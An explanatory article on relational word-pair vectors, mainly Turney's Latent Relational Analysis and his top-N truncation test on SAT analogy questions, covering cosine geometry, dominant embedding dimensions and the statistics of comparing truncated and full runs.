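# Is the meaning of a word-pair vector concentrated in a few entries? Top-N truncation tests and the difficulty of reading relational vectors

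## How is a word pair turned into a vector, and what does concentrated content mean?

A word-pair vector, or relational vector, is a list of numbers that represents the relation between two words, such as *ostrich* and *bird*. Programs compute the numbers from large collections of text. When the vectors of two word pairs point in nearly the same direction, the two relations are probably alike, so programs can compare relations using arithmetic.

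Peter Turney, a researcher at the National Research Council Canada, introduced Latent Relational Analysis (LRA), one of the early methods for turning word pairs into vectors, in *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis* (2004). He described it most fully in *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006). Each number, or entry, in an LRA vector belongs to a pattern, a short phrase that joins two words in text, such as "Y such as the X". Turney suspected that the vectors are distributed representations, in which the content is spread over many entries and no single entry carries it. If the content were instead concentrated in a few entries, one might be able to read the relation from them. For example, the largest entry for ostrich:bird might belong to the pattern "is the largest", as in "the ostrich is the largest bird". To test his idea, Turney kept only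 the N largest entries of each vector and set the others to zero. What this test can establish depends on how the vectors are built and on what "concentrated" means.

### Relational similarity and the SAT questions

Turney takes the distinction between attributes and relations from cognitive psychology. An attribute is a predicate with one argument, as in "X is red", while a relation takes two or more, as in "X collides with Y". Dog and wolf share many attributes, so their attributional similarity is high. Relational similarity holds between pairs of words, as in "dog is to bark as cat is to meow".

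Relational similarity between word pairs cannot be derived by adding up the attributional similarities between their corresponding words. In mason:stone and carpenter:wood, the first words are similar because both name artisans, and the second words are similar because both name materials. *From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) shows that such similarities are not enough. Mason, carpenter, potter and glassblower are all similar words, and so are stone, wood, clay and glass, yet it does not follow that mason is to glass as carpenter is to clay. Pairs can also share a relation when their corresponding words are not very similar. Traffic is to a street as water is to a riverbed, although traffic is not much like water.

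To measure this, Turney needed questions with known answers, so he took them from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which included multiple-choice analogies until 2005. Each question has one word pair, called the stem, and five choices. For the stem mason:stone, the choices are teacher:chalk, carpenter:wood, soldier:gun, photograph:camera and book:word. The answer is carpenter:wood, because a mason shapes stone and a carpenter shapes wood. Teacher:chalk and soldier:gun come close, but teachers and soldiers use chalk and guns as tools rather than shaping them.

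Turney's set holds 374 such questions: 190 from a book of actual SAT exams, 90 from unofficial preparation websites, 80 from guidebooks and 14 from the Educational Testing Service website (Turney and Littman, 2005, *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*). Random guessing would get 20% right. Always choosing the pair whose words occur together most often does worse, at 11.8%, as does always choosing the rarest combination, at 16.8%, presumably because the question writers chose wrong answers that would defeat both strategies. Adding up word resemblances, the shortcut described above, beats chance, but the best of the six measures that Turney tried reached only 35.0%.

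The questions also test meaning more heavily than some better-known collections do. *Google* and *BATS*, the two most familiar English analogy benchmarks, consist mostly of grammatical relations such as member:members::fact:facts, as *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) points out.

The human score used for comparison on the SAT set, about 57%, is an estimate. Turney and Littman started from the mean verbal score of college-bound seniors in 2002, which was 504 on a scale from 200 to 800, and calculated that a student who answered every question would need to get about 57% right to reach it. Analogies were only some of the exam's 78 verbal questions and may have been harder than the rest, so the true human average on analogies may be a little lower.

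### How the cosine picks an answer

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For vectors $r$ and $s$ with $n$ entries each,

$$\cos(r,s)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}}.$$

The result is +1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling every entry of a vector does not change the result. This suits count data, because a common word pair has a long vector and a rare pair has a short one, though both pairs may have the same relation.

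To answer a question, a program computes the cosine between the stem's vector and each choice's vector, and picks the choice with the highest value. Turney and Littman first did this with simple vectors. They placed each of 64 joining terms, such as "of", "for" and "such as", between the two words in both orders, and used the AltaVista search engine to count the web pages containing each of the 128 resulting phrases. The logarithms of these counts were the vector's entries. For example, "traffic in the street" had 544 hits and "street on traffic" had 7, while "water in the riverbed" had 77 and "riverbed on water" had none.

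With these vectors, the stem traffic:street had a cosine of 0.693 with water:riverbed, the right answer, and 0.688 with car:garage, so the program chose correctly by a margin of 0.005. Over the whole set, it answered 176 questions correctly, or 47.1%. The size of the margin was a good indicator of whether an answer was correct. Where the margin is this small, a very small change to the vectors can change the answer.

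### Latent Relational Analysis, step by step

LRA still compares vectors by their cosine but builds them differently. Turney illustrates it with a question in which the stem is quart:volume and the correct answer is mile:distance.

Many word pairs rarely occur close together in text, so LRA also uses similar pairs. It looks up ten near-synonyms for each word in an automatically built thesaurus and forms alternate pairs by replacing one word at a time. The alternates for quart:volume include pint:volume, gallon:volume and quart:output. Of the twenty alternates, LRA keeps the three whose words most often occur together in a phrase of at most five words. For quart:volume, these are liter:volume, gallon:volume and pumping:volume. The last is plainly a mistake, which a later step has to deal with.

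Next comes a search through about 50 billion words of English, mostly from the websites of American universities, for phrases that begin with one word of the pair and end with the other. At least one word and at most three must stand between them. Quart:volume turns up in "volume in quarts", "quarts of volume" and "volume of milk in quarts", for instance. (The search ignores suffixes.)

LRA then turns each phrase into several patterns by replacing any, all or none of the words in the middle with a wildcard that matches exactly one word. For example, "of milk in" yields eight patterns, including "of \* in", "\* milk in" and "\* \* \*". In general, a phrase of $n$ words, including the word pair, produces $2^{n-2}$ patterns. This gives millions of patterns in total, and LRA keeps the 4,000 that occur with the largest number of different word pairs.

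The counts go into a matrix with a row for every word pair and two columns for every pattern, one for each order of the words. The 374 questions contain 2,244 word pairs. The alternates multiply that by four, and entering every pair in both orders doubles it to 17,952. Some pairs drop out, mostly because their words never occur together within five words, and 17,232 rows remain. The matrix has 8,000 columns, and only 5.8% of its cells are nonzero, so an average row has about 460 nonzero entries. In the row for quart:volume, the column for "volume in quart" holds a 10 and the column for "quart in volume" a 4.

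Raw counts would give too much weight to patterns that occur with everything. LRA corrects for this with the entropy of each column, a measure of how evenly a pattern's occurrences are spread over the word pairs. Let $x_{ij}$ be the count in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $m$ be the number of rows. Then

$$p_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}x_{kj}},\qquad H_j=-\sum_{k=1}^{m}p_{kj}\log p_{kj},\qquad w_j=1-\frac{H_j}{\log m},$$

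and the new value of the cell is $w_j\log(x_{ij}+1)$. A pattern that occurs equally often with every pair has the highest possible entropy, $\log m$, and gets weight 0. A pattern that occurs with a single pair gets weight 1. The logarithm has a side effect that matters for any question about large and small entries. A count of 1,000 is a hundred times a count of 10, but after the transformation it is less than three times as large (6.9 against 2.4). Large counts thus lose most of their dominance before anyone looks at the vectors.

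The next step is smoothing by singular value decomposition (SVD), which factorises the weighted matrix as $X=U\Sigma V^{T}$. The columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Keeping the $k$ largest singular values and their columns in $U$ and $V$ gives $\hat{X}=U_k\Sigma_kV_k^{T}$, the closest matrix of rank $k$ to $X$ by the sum of squared differences between cells. Turney set $k$ to 300, and values between 100 and 900 made no significant difference to the score.

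Turney and Pantel collect several compatible explanations for why discarding part of a matrix can help. The discarded part may be mostly noise. Reducing thousands of patterns to a few hundred dimensions may reveal hidden regularities, including indirect ones, where two items never share a context but occur in similar contexts. SVD may also make up for missing text. The original matrix is mostly zeros because the corpus is finite, while the smoothed matrix is dense. After smoothing, a row that had a few hundred nonzero entries has nonzero values, some of them possibly negative, in nearly all of its 8,000 columns.

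LRA can compute cosines without using all 8,000 entries. Because the columns of $V_k$ are perpendicular and of length one, the rows of the smaller matrix $U_k\Sigma_k$ have exactly the same dot products as the rows of $\hat{X}$. Every word pair therefore has two vectors that give the same cosines, one with 300 entries and one with 8,000. Only the longer vector has entries that each correspond to a pattern a person can look up.

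Finally, LRA compares the four versions of quart:volume (the original and three alternates) with the four versions of mile:distance, which gives sixteen cosines. The two original pairs have a cosine of 0.525. LRA discards every combination that scores lower, on the theory that the substitution has probably changed the meaning, and averages the rest. Ten of the sixteen remain, with an average of 0.677. All four combinations that involve pumping:volume are discarded, so the earlier mistake does not affect the average here. When Turney averaged all sixteen cosines instead, the share of correct answers over the whole question set fell from 56.1% to 40.4%.

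| Choice for quart:volume | Cosine of the original pairs | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| day:night | 0.327 | 0.374 |
| mile:distance (correct) | 0.525 | 0.677 |
| decade:century | 0.327 | 0.389 |
| friction:heat | 0.336 | 0.428 |
| part:whole | 0.330 | 0.370 |

### The baseline score

LRA answered 210 of the 374 questions correctly (56.1%) and 160 incorrectly. It skipped the other four because neither the stem nor its alternates occurred in any phrase in the corpus. Turney's *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis* (2005) gives 56.4% because it awards each skipped question a fifth of a point, the average score for a random guess. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51.0% to 61.2%. It includes the human estimate of 57%, but it is wide enough that a difference of two or three points between versions of the method means little.

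Turney also removed parts of LRA to see what each contributed. Without the near-synonyms, the score dropped significantly, to 49.5%. Without SVD, it dropped to 52.9%, which was not a significant difference, so the evidence for smoothing comes more from its results elsewhere than from these questions. The simpler method with 64 fixed joining terms scored only 38.5% when Turney ran it on the same corpus as LRA.

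Newer models have long outperformed LRA on SAT analogies. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored 65.2%, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). In *RelBERT*, Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023) reached 73.3% with a small language model they had trained to produce relation vectors, and they measured 62.5% or 79.6% for GPT-4, depending on the wording of the prompt. LRA is still a useful case because the entries of its vectors have names, unlike those of most later vectors.

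The other common way to represent a word pair is the offset vector, the difference between the two words' vectors, so that king minus man should be close to queen minus woman. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still uses offsets, for instance, to complete analogies between sentences. On the SAT questions, however, Ushio and colleagues scored only 47.1% with offsets between fastText word vectors.

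### Three senses of "concentrated"

Someone who calls the content of a word-pair vector concentrated in a few entries may be making a claim about size. The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared entries, and one can ask how much of that sum a few entries account for. If $K$ is the set of entries one keeps, their energy share is

$$E_K=\frac{\sum_{i\in K} r_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}.$$

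A vector with 8,000 entries, ten of which together have an energy share of 90%, is highly concentrated in this sense. Calculating the energy share requires only the vector, not knowledge of what its entries stand for or how the vector will be used.

The claim may instead be that a few entries suffice for a task. To test this, one keeps those entries, sets the others to zero, and checks whether the program performs about as well as before. In an SAT question, the result depends not just on a single vector but on the stem, all five choices, and how far ahead the right choice was originally. A different task could give a different result with the same vectors. "About as well" also needs a definition, because on 374 questions a fairly large drop can fail to reach statistical significance.

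The claim may instead be about readability, meaning that a person can tell what the relation is by looking at a few entries. This was the hope about ostrich:bird and "is the largest". Readability requires the entries to have intelligible names, and it depends on the reader as well as the vector. It also depends on the choice of axes, the directions to which the entries belong, because the same vector has different entries on different axes.

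None of these claims implies another. A few entries may hold most of a vector's energy without being enough for a good score or making the vector readable, and they may be enough for a good score without being readable to a person. A truncation test like Turney's directly tests only whether a few entries suffice for answering SAT questions, but Turney also drew a conclusion about readability from it, that interpreting the vectors "is not trivial".

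## What happens to cosine similarity when the small entries are set to zero?

Top-N truncation keeps a vector's N largest entries by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. This shortens the vector and usually changes its direction somewhat. Cosine similarity ignores length, so only the change in direction can alter a program's answers.

### How far truncation turns a vector

Let $r$ be a vector, $K$ the set of entries to keep, and $r_K$ the truncated vector. In the dot product of $r$ and $r_K$, every term outside $K$ contains a zero, and the remaining terms add up to the squared length of $r_K$. Dividing by the two lengths gives

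$$\cos(r,r_K)=\frac{\lVert r_K\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert r_K\rVert}=\frac{\lVert r_K\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}=\sqrt{E_K}.$$

The cosine between a vector and its truncated form is therefore the square root of the energy share. A vector that keeps 99% of its squared length turns by about 6°, one that keeps 90% turns by 18°, and one that keeps half turns by 45°. The square root makes the loss look smaller than it is, since a vector that loses half its squared length still has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. The top-N truncation comes closest to the original direction of all vectors with at most N nonzero entries.

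Truncation multiplies the vector's length by $\sqrt{E_K}$. Multiplying the truncated vector by $1/\sqrt{E_K}$ would restore its length but would not change any cosine. No rescaling can restore the original direction, because the entries set to zero stay at zero.

In an analogy question, the program truncates both of the vectors it compares, and each keeps its own largest entries. Angles obey the triangle inequality: the angle between two vectors is never larger than the sum of their angles to any third vector. Applying this rule twice, to vectors $r$ and $s$ that keep the sets $K$ and $L$, gives

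$$\bigl|\theta(r_K,s_L)-\theta(r,s)\bigr|\;\le\;\arccos\sqrt{E_K}+\arccos\sqrt{E_L},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors, $E_K$ is the energy share that $r$ keeps and $E_L$ the share that $s$ keeps. Truncation therefore moves the angle between two vectors by at most the sum of the angles through which each vector turns. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, rewrites the triangle inequality in terms of cosines, to speed up searches for similar vectors, and shows that it gives the tightest bound available from the cosines alone.

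Even so, the bound guarantees little for analogy questions. Quart:volume and mile:distance have a cosine of 0.525, or an angle of 58°. If each vector kept 90% of its squared length, the new angle could be anywhere from 21° to 95°, and the cosine anywhere from 0.93 to −0.09. In the traffic:street question, the right choice's cosine was only 0.005 higher than the runner-up's, a difference of 0.4°, so the bound guarantees the same answer only if all three vectors keep more than 99.9997% of their squared length. Most truncations change the angles far less than the worst case. But the share of squared length alone isn't enough to predict whether the answers will stay the same, so one has to run the test.

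### A worked example with five entries

Take the vectors $a=(3,2,1,1,1)$ and $b=(2,3,1,1,1)$. Each has a squared length of 16, and their dot product is 15, so their cosine is 15/16.

| N | Truncated $a$ | Truncated $b$ | Energy share of each | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 9/16 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 13/16 | 12/13 ≈ 0.923 |
| 5 | (3, 2, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 15/16 ≈ 0.938 |

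When only the largest entry of each vector is kept (N=1), the cosine falls from nearly 1 to exactly 0, even though each vector keeps more than half of its squared length. Only positions that are nonzero in both vectors contribute to the dot product, and here the two kept entries are in different positions. At N=2 the cosine returns almost to its original value. The angle shifts by about 2°, although the angle bound allows up to 51°.

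A low score after truncation can therefore have two causes. The content of each vector may be spread over many entries, or each vector may be fairly concentrated but two vectors may express the same relation through different entries. Suppose the first entry belongs to the pattern "X carves the Y" and the second to "X shapes the Y". The largest entry for mason:stone might be the first, and the largest for carpenter:wood the second. If truncation kept only those entries, the cosine of the two vectors would be zero, even though a person would get the right idea about the relation from either entry.

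Truncating only one vector helps tell these cases apart. The cosine between $(3,0,0,0,0)$ and the full vector $b$ is 0.5, because $b$ still has a 2 in the first position.

Truncation can also raise a cosine. The vectors $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, but at N=1 they become identical, with a cosine of 1. If the small entries contain what distinguishes two relations, removing them makes the wrong choices in a question look better. A high cosine between two truncated vectors is therefore no evidence that truncation has preserved their content.

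### How much would the largest entries hold by chance?

Even in a vector of random numbers, some entries are larger than others, so the largest entries always hold more than their proportional share of the squared length. A claim of concentration needs a baseline. The usual one is a long vector whose entries follow a normal distribution with mean zero. If $p$ is the fraction of entries that one keeps and $t$ is the absolute value, in standard deviations, that this fraction exceeds, then the expected energy share is

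$$E(p)=p+2t\,\varphi(t),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

| Entries kept, by absolute value | Expected energy share | Angle to the original vector |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% | about 8% | 73° |
| Largest 10% | about 44% | 48° |
| Largest 50% | about 93% | 15° |

A random 1%, 10% or 50% of the entries would hold, on average, the same percentage of a vector's squared length. Finding that the largest half of the entries hold 93% of it is not evidence of concentration, because the largest half of a set of normally distributed random numbers would hold about as much. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the activations inside a language model. It derives the error from zeroing the smallest values of a normally distributed vector and compares it with the error from zeroing values at random.

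Real vectors can far exceed the baseline. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) studied 300-entry GloVe word vectors transformed by independent component analysis (ICA), which tends to produce few large entries per vector. With the vector for *ultraviolet* scaled to length one, its five largest entries are 0.535, 0.265, 0.220, 0.142 and 0.140. Their squares add up to 0.44, whereas the squares of the five largest of 300 normally distributed entries would add up to about an eighth of the total.

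The normal-distribution baseline suits dense vectors better than sparse ones. Before smoothing, an average row of the LRA matrix has about 460 nonzero entries out of 8,000, because most word pairs never occur with most patterns. The largest 6% of its entries therefore account for all of its squared length, compared with about 31% for a normal distribution. SVD then fills in the zeros, so the share of squared length in an LRA vector's largest entries depends on whether one calculates it before or after that step.

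### Cosine as a sum of products

Energy share describes one vector at a time, but a cosine depends on two. If $\hat r$ and $\hat s$ are the vectors after scaling to length one, the cosine is a plain sum:

$$\cos(r,s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r_i\,\hat s_i.$$

Each term is one axis's contribution to the cosine, and Yamagiwa and colleagues treat it as similarity in a particular respect. For example, *ultraviolet* and *light* have a cosine of 0.485. Their entries are 0.535 and 0.554 on an axis that Yamagiwa and colleagues label "spectrum", whose top words include "infrared", "sunlight" and "glow". The product of these two entries is 0.296, or 61% of the cosine. The next largest product, on a chemistry axis, is 0.030.

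A large entry in one word's vector adds little to the cosine similarity if the other word's entry on the same axis is small. The third-largest entry for *light*, at 0.230, is on an axis whose top words are "welterweight", "heavyweight" and "middleweight", presumably because of boxing's weight classes. *Ultraviolet* has a small entry on that axis, so the product of the two entries is only 0.014. A general description of what *light* means would need this entry, but it explains almost nothing about why *light* is similar to *ultraviolet*.

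Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how few products are enough to approximate the full cosine. For each word pair in a set drawn from standard similarity tests, they added up only the largest products, then correlated these partial sums with the full cosines. They did this on ICA axes and on principal-component axes, which follow the directions of greatest variance. The full cosines are the same on both sets of axes.

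| Products kept, out of 300 | Correlation with full cosine, ICA axes | Correlation with full cosine, principal-component axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.432 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.761 |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.982 |

The ten largest of the 300 products track the cosine well on the ICA axes, but this is weaker evidence for concentration than it may seem, because choosing the largest products requires both vectors, while top-N truncation looks at each vector separately. In the five-entry example, keeping the largest product gives 6/16 = 0.375, while keeping the largest entry of each vector gives 0. Selecting the largest products also discards the negative products first, which removes the evidence that two words differ.

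A truncated cosine can track the full cosine and still be less useful. With all 300 products, the word vectors reached an average rank correlation of 0.59 with human similarity ratings, and with only the ten largest products on ICA axes they still reached 0.49. But on analogies such as those between countries and capitals, accuracy fell from 63% with all the products to 57% with 50, 26% with ten and 2% with one. The analogy task requires picking one word from a vocabulary of 400,000, so a small error in the cosine can put a wrong word first.

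### When a few large entries dominate the cosine

So far the danger has been that truncation removes content. On some vectors the opposite problem arises: a few entries are so large that they determine the cosine, although they say little about meaning. Suppose two vectors both have an entry of 10 on the same axis, while their other entries form parts $u$ and $v$ of length one. Their cosine is

$$\frac{100+u\cdot v}{101},$$

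which is 1 if the other parts are identical and still 0.98 if they are exact opposites. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses this kind of argument to explain why certain vectors in image-processing networks remain similar from one image to the next.

A large entry that is the same in every vector narrows the range of the cosines without changing their order, so a multiple-choice program would still pick the same answers. If the entry varies between vectors, the order changes too. A vector with a 10 on that axis and one with a 1 have a cosine between 0.63 and 0.77, whatever their other parts contain, so the program would always rate them less similar than two vectors that both have a 10.

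Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found both effects in early language models. They compared half a million random pairs of tokens (the words and other units into which a model divides text) and calculated how much each of the 768 entries contributed to the average cosine. In two of the later layers of the model XLNet, one entry contributed about 99% or more. In XLNet's final layer, the leading entry averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Removing that leading entry also changed which pairs looked similar, and the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. In the next-to-last layer of the model BERT, they explained 4.6%. For the older word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe, the cosines without the leading entry still explained 99.8% and 98.7% of the variance, respectively.

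These "rogue dimensions", as Timkey and van Schijndel call them, responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, even though they had a large effect on the cosine. This mismatch was milder in BERT. Subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the cosines closer to human similarity ratings in nearly all layers, so the vectors already contained information about word meaning that the uncorrected cosine had not reflected.

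Later work shows that such entries can be useful to a model without carrying much specific meaning. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined the final layer of eight newer models. In each, at most a few dozen of several thousand entries have extreme values for most texts. Pythia-12b has 36 such entries out of 5,120. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random entries made almost no difference. In two of the other models, zeroing the extreme entries also had little effect.

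Macocco and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the 36 extreme entries and setting everything else to zero, which is close to a top-N truncation. Accuracy dropped to 4.7%, and the model predicted only 195 different tokens instead of 7,504, with "the" by far the most common. The large entries mainly raise the probability of frequent words, so selecting entries by size would have discarded most of what distinguishes one context from another.

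### When can one trust the cosine?

The size of the problem varies greatly between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in models of this kind one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are only 30 to 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for as much of the variance.

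Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, uses the share of total variance in the single most variable entry as a simple diagnostic. The study compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 text-embedding models, using seven datasets. In ten of the models this share was below 1%, and the best alternative's rank correlation with the correct labels was on average only 0.001 higher than cosine's. In the other nine, the difference was 0.055. Measures based on the rank order of a vector's entries did well because they count a huge entry only as the highest rank. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one entry and an average cosine of 0.996 between random texts.

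Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each program's vectors. In the nine programs with concentrated variance, this eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage and raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10% of the advantage. The dominant directions therefore very likely cause the advantage, although removing them also removes anything else they contain. In the ten programs with evenly spread variance, removing the ten highest-variance directions slightly lowered cosine's score, so such directions are not always noise.

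Cosine can also mislead after dominant entries have been corrected for. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models 30 different personas and tried to identify the persona from the models' internal vectors. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that learned a weight for each entry scored between 0.73 and 0.97, while cosine similarity scored between 0.56 and 0.77. Standard corrections for dominant directions did not close the gap.

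Comparing the vectors along just ten directions, chosen using the correct answers, raised the cosine-based scores by 0.10 to 0.14. Using ten directions chosen for their large variance instead gave slightly worse scores than using the whole vector. A small part of the vector therefore contained much of the relevant information, but size was a poor guide to finding it. When Sun and colleagues classified the sentiment of single sentences, however, directions chosen using the correct answers brought no consistent gain. In related work on sentences, *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) reports that the cosine between different vectors for the same sentence did not predict how well each kind of vector performed on various tasks.

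In LRA, the logarithm keeps any single count from becoming very large, but the vectors may still share a large component. The weighted counts are never negative, so the strongest direction that SVD finds has the same sign for every word pair. For quart:volume, the four wrong choices, which include day:night and friction:heat, all have cosines between 0.327 and 0.336, although their relations have little in common. These scores are compatible with a shared component. If many of the largest entries in a smoothed vector belong to patterns common to most word pairs, top-N truncation will keep those patterns first and drop the rarer ones that distinguish a relation.

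## What did the original top-N test find, and how much does it show?

Turney covers the top-N test in about a page of his 2006 paper. He had looked in LRA's vectors for entries as informative as "is the largest" for ostrich:bird but found "no such convenient patterns", so he designed the test to check whether the content was spread across many entries.

LRA normally compares 300-entry vectors. For the test, Turney used their 8,000-entry equivalents, in which each entry belongs to a named pattern. He kept the N largest entries of every vector, set the others to zero, and ran the rest of LRA as usual, including the near-synonyms and the filter that discards poor alternates. He reasoned that if the N largest entries hold most of the meaning, the truncation should make little difference to the score.

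| Entries kept (N) | Correct | Wrong | Skipped | Correct, % of all 374 | Share of the full gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 179 | 81 | 30.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 146 | 206 | 22 | 39.0 | 53% |
| 10 | 167 | 201 | 6 | 44.7 | 68% |
| 30 | 174 | 196 | 4 | 46.5 | 73% |
| 100 | 178 | 192 | 4 | 47.6 | 76% |
| 300 | 192 | 178 | 4 | 51.3 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 172 | 4 | 52.9 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 207 | 163 | 4 | 55.3 | 98% |
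| 8,000 (no truncation) | 210 | 160 | 4 | 56.1 | 100% |

The last column compares each score with random guessing, which gets 20% right. Full LRA scores 36.1 points above chance, and LRA with only the ten largest entries of each vector scores 24.7 points above it, or 68% of the full gain.

Turney found that scores up to N=100 were significantly below the full score, but those from N=300 upwards were not. He concluded that for a typical question "we need to examine the top 300 patterns" to explain why LRA preferred one choice to another. More generally, he concluded that a vector contains more information than any small set of patterns, and he called the vector a distributed representation.

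Ten entries make up one eight-hundredth of the vector but provide about two thirds of the gain. Going from ten entries to 100 adds only 11 correct answers, and going from 100 to all 8,000 adds another 32. Even 300 entries are less than 4% of the vector, so someone who expected the meaning to be spread evenly could reasonably call this result concentrated. But 300 patterns are a lot for a person to interpret. Turney's claim that interpretation is not trivial is therefore easier to defend than his claim that the content spreads over the whole vector.

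LRA skipped 81 questions at N=1, where each vector has only one positive entry. The cosine of two such vectors is 1 if their entries are in the same position and 0 if they are not. LRA calculates 80 cosines per question, counting the alternates, and cannot answer if all the choices score the same. If the largest entries fell at random among 8,000 positions, at least one match would occur in about 1% of questions, but LRA answered 78%. The largest entries must therefore belong to a fairly small number of patterns that many word pairs share, which fits the suspicion that smoothed vectors have a large common component.

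These entries are still informative. At N=1, LRA was right on 38.9% of the questions it answered, nearly twice the rate for guessing. Giving it a fifth of a point for each skipped question, as Turney did in 2005, raises its share of the full gain at N=1 from 29% to 41%.

### Where does the number 300 come from?

Turney compared each truncated run with the full run using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference in correct answers at least as large as the one observed if both runs had the same underlying success rate. On 374 questions, a truncated run must have about 28 fewer correct answers than the full run for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. LRA had 32 fewer at N=100 and 18 fewer at N=300. Turney tested no value in between, so the difference could stop being significant anywhere from just above N=100 to N=300.

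The loss of 4.8 percentage points at N=300 was not statistically significant, but it could still be real. A 95% confidence interval calculated in the same way runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 12, so the data are compatible both with no loss and with a loss larger than the one Turney measured at N=10.

The dividing line of N=300 depends on the number of questions as well as on the vectors. If Turney had had about 900 questions and the percentages had stayed the same, the score at N=300 would have been significantly below the full score, and his rule would have given 1,000 patterns instead. With about 1,900 questions, it would have given 3,000.

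Elsewhere in the same paper, Turney interprets a similar result differently. LRA got 12 fewer answers correct without SVD. That drop was not significant either, but he suggested that a larger set of questions would probably reveal a real loss. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the 18 correct answers that LRA lost at N=300.

Still, Turney set out to show that a few entries are not enough, and these objections don't undermine that part of his conclusion. The losses at N=1, 3 and 10 are large enough to detect even with a test that misses many real differences. With more questions, the test would have detected losses at higher N too, which would suggest a more distributed vector.

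With a simple correction for multiple comparisons, the rule would have selected 30 patterns instead of 300. Turney made eight comparisons with the same baseline, and the more comparisons one makes, the likelier it is that at least one will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier findings that uncorrected comparisons of this kind produce too many false discoveries and unstable rankings. The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.625%. Under that limit, the loss at N=10 remains significant (the probability of so large a difference by chance is about 0.2%), but the loss at N=30 does not (about 1%).

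Whether Turney needed this correction is debatable, because his comparisons have a natural order, from the most severe truncation to the mildest, and he was looking for the point at which the losses stop being significant. But that point could be 30 or 3,000 entries, depending on reasonable statistical choices, so it is a poor estimate of how many patterns an explanation needs. The finding that ten entries do worse than the full vector holds up under either choice.

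### What would a paired test show?

Both runs were tested on the same 374 questions, and many of those questions are probably easy or hard for both. Fisher's test treats the results as if they came from two separate sets of questions. A paired test, which accounts for the overlap, can detect smaller differences.

McNemar's test does so by looking only at the questions on which the runs disagree. Let $b$ be the number that full LRA gets right and truncated LRA gets wrong, and $c$ the number for which the reverse holds. The test calculates

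$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe this as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data. It remains in use: *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies a version with a small correction, replacing the numerator by $(|b-c|-1)^2$.

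Turney's paper gives only totals, so at N=300 we know that $b-c$ is 210 − 192 = 18, but we don't know $b+c$. The result is above 3.84 if $b+c$ is at most 84, or at most 74 with the correction. The sum could be as low as 18, if truncation only ever turned right answers into wrong ones. If the two runs were unrelated, its expected value would be about 186. The runs share the same word pairs and the largest entries of every vector, so the sum is probably well below 186, but we can't tell from the totals whether it is 84 or less.

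At N=1,000, where LRA lost 12 answers, the difference is significant only if the runs disagree on at most 36 questions. At N=3,000, the difference is three answers, which would not be significant for any value of $b+c$.

The same requirement can take the form of a correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the standard error of the difference between two scores on the same questions is

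$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two systems' scores on individual questions. The more often the same questions defeat both systems, the smaller the error. For Turney's two runs, each with a standard error of about 2.6 points, a correlation above roughly 0.55 would make the loss at N=300 significant. Miller calls the improvement from pairing "free", because it requires no extra questions, and recommends it whenever two systems answer the same ones.

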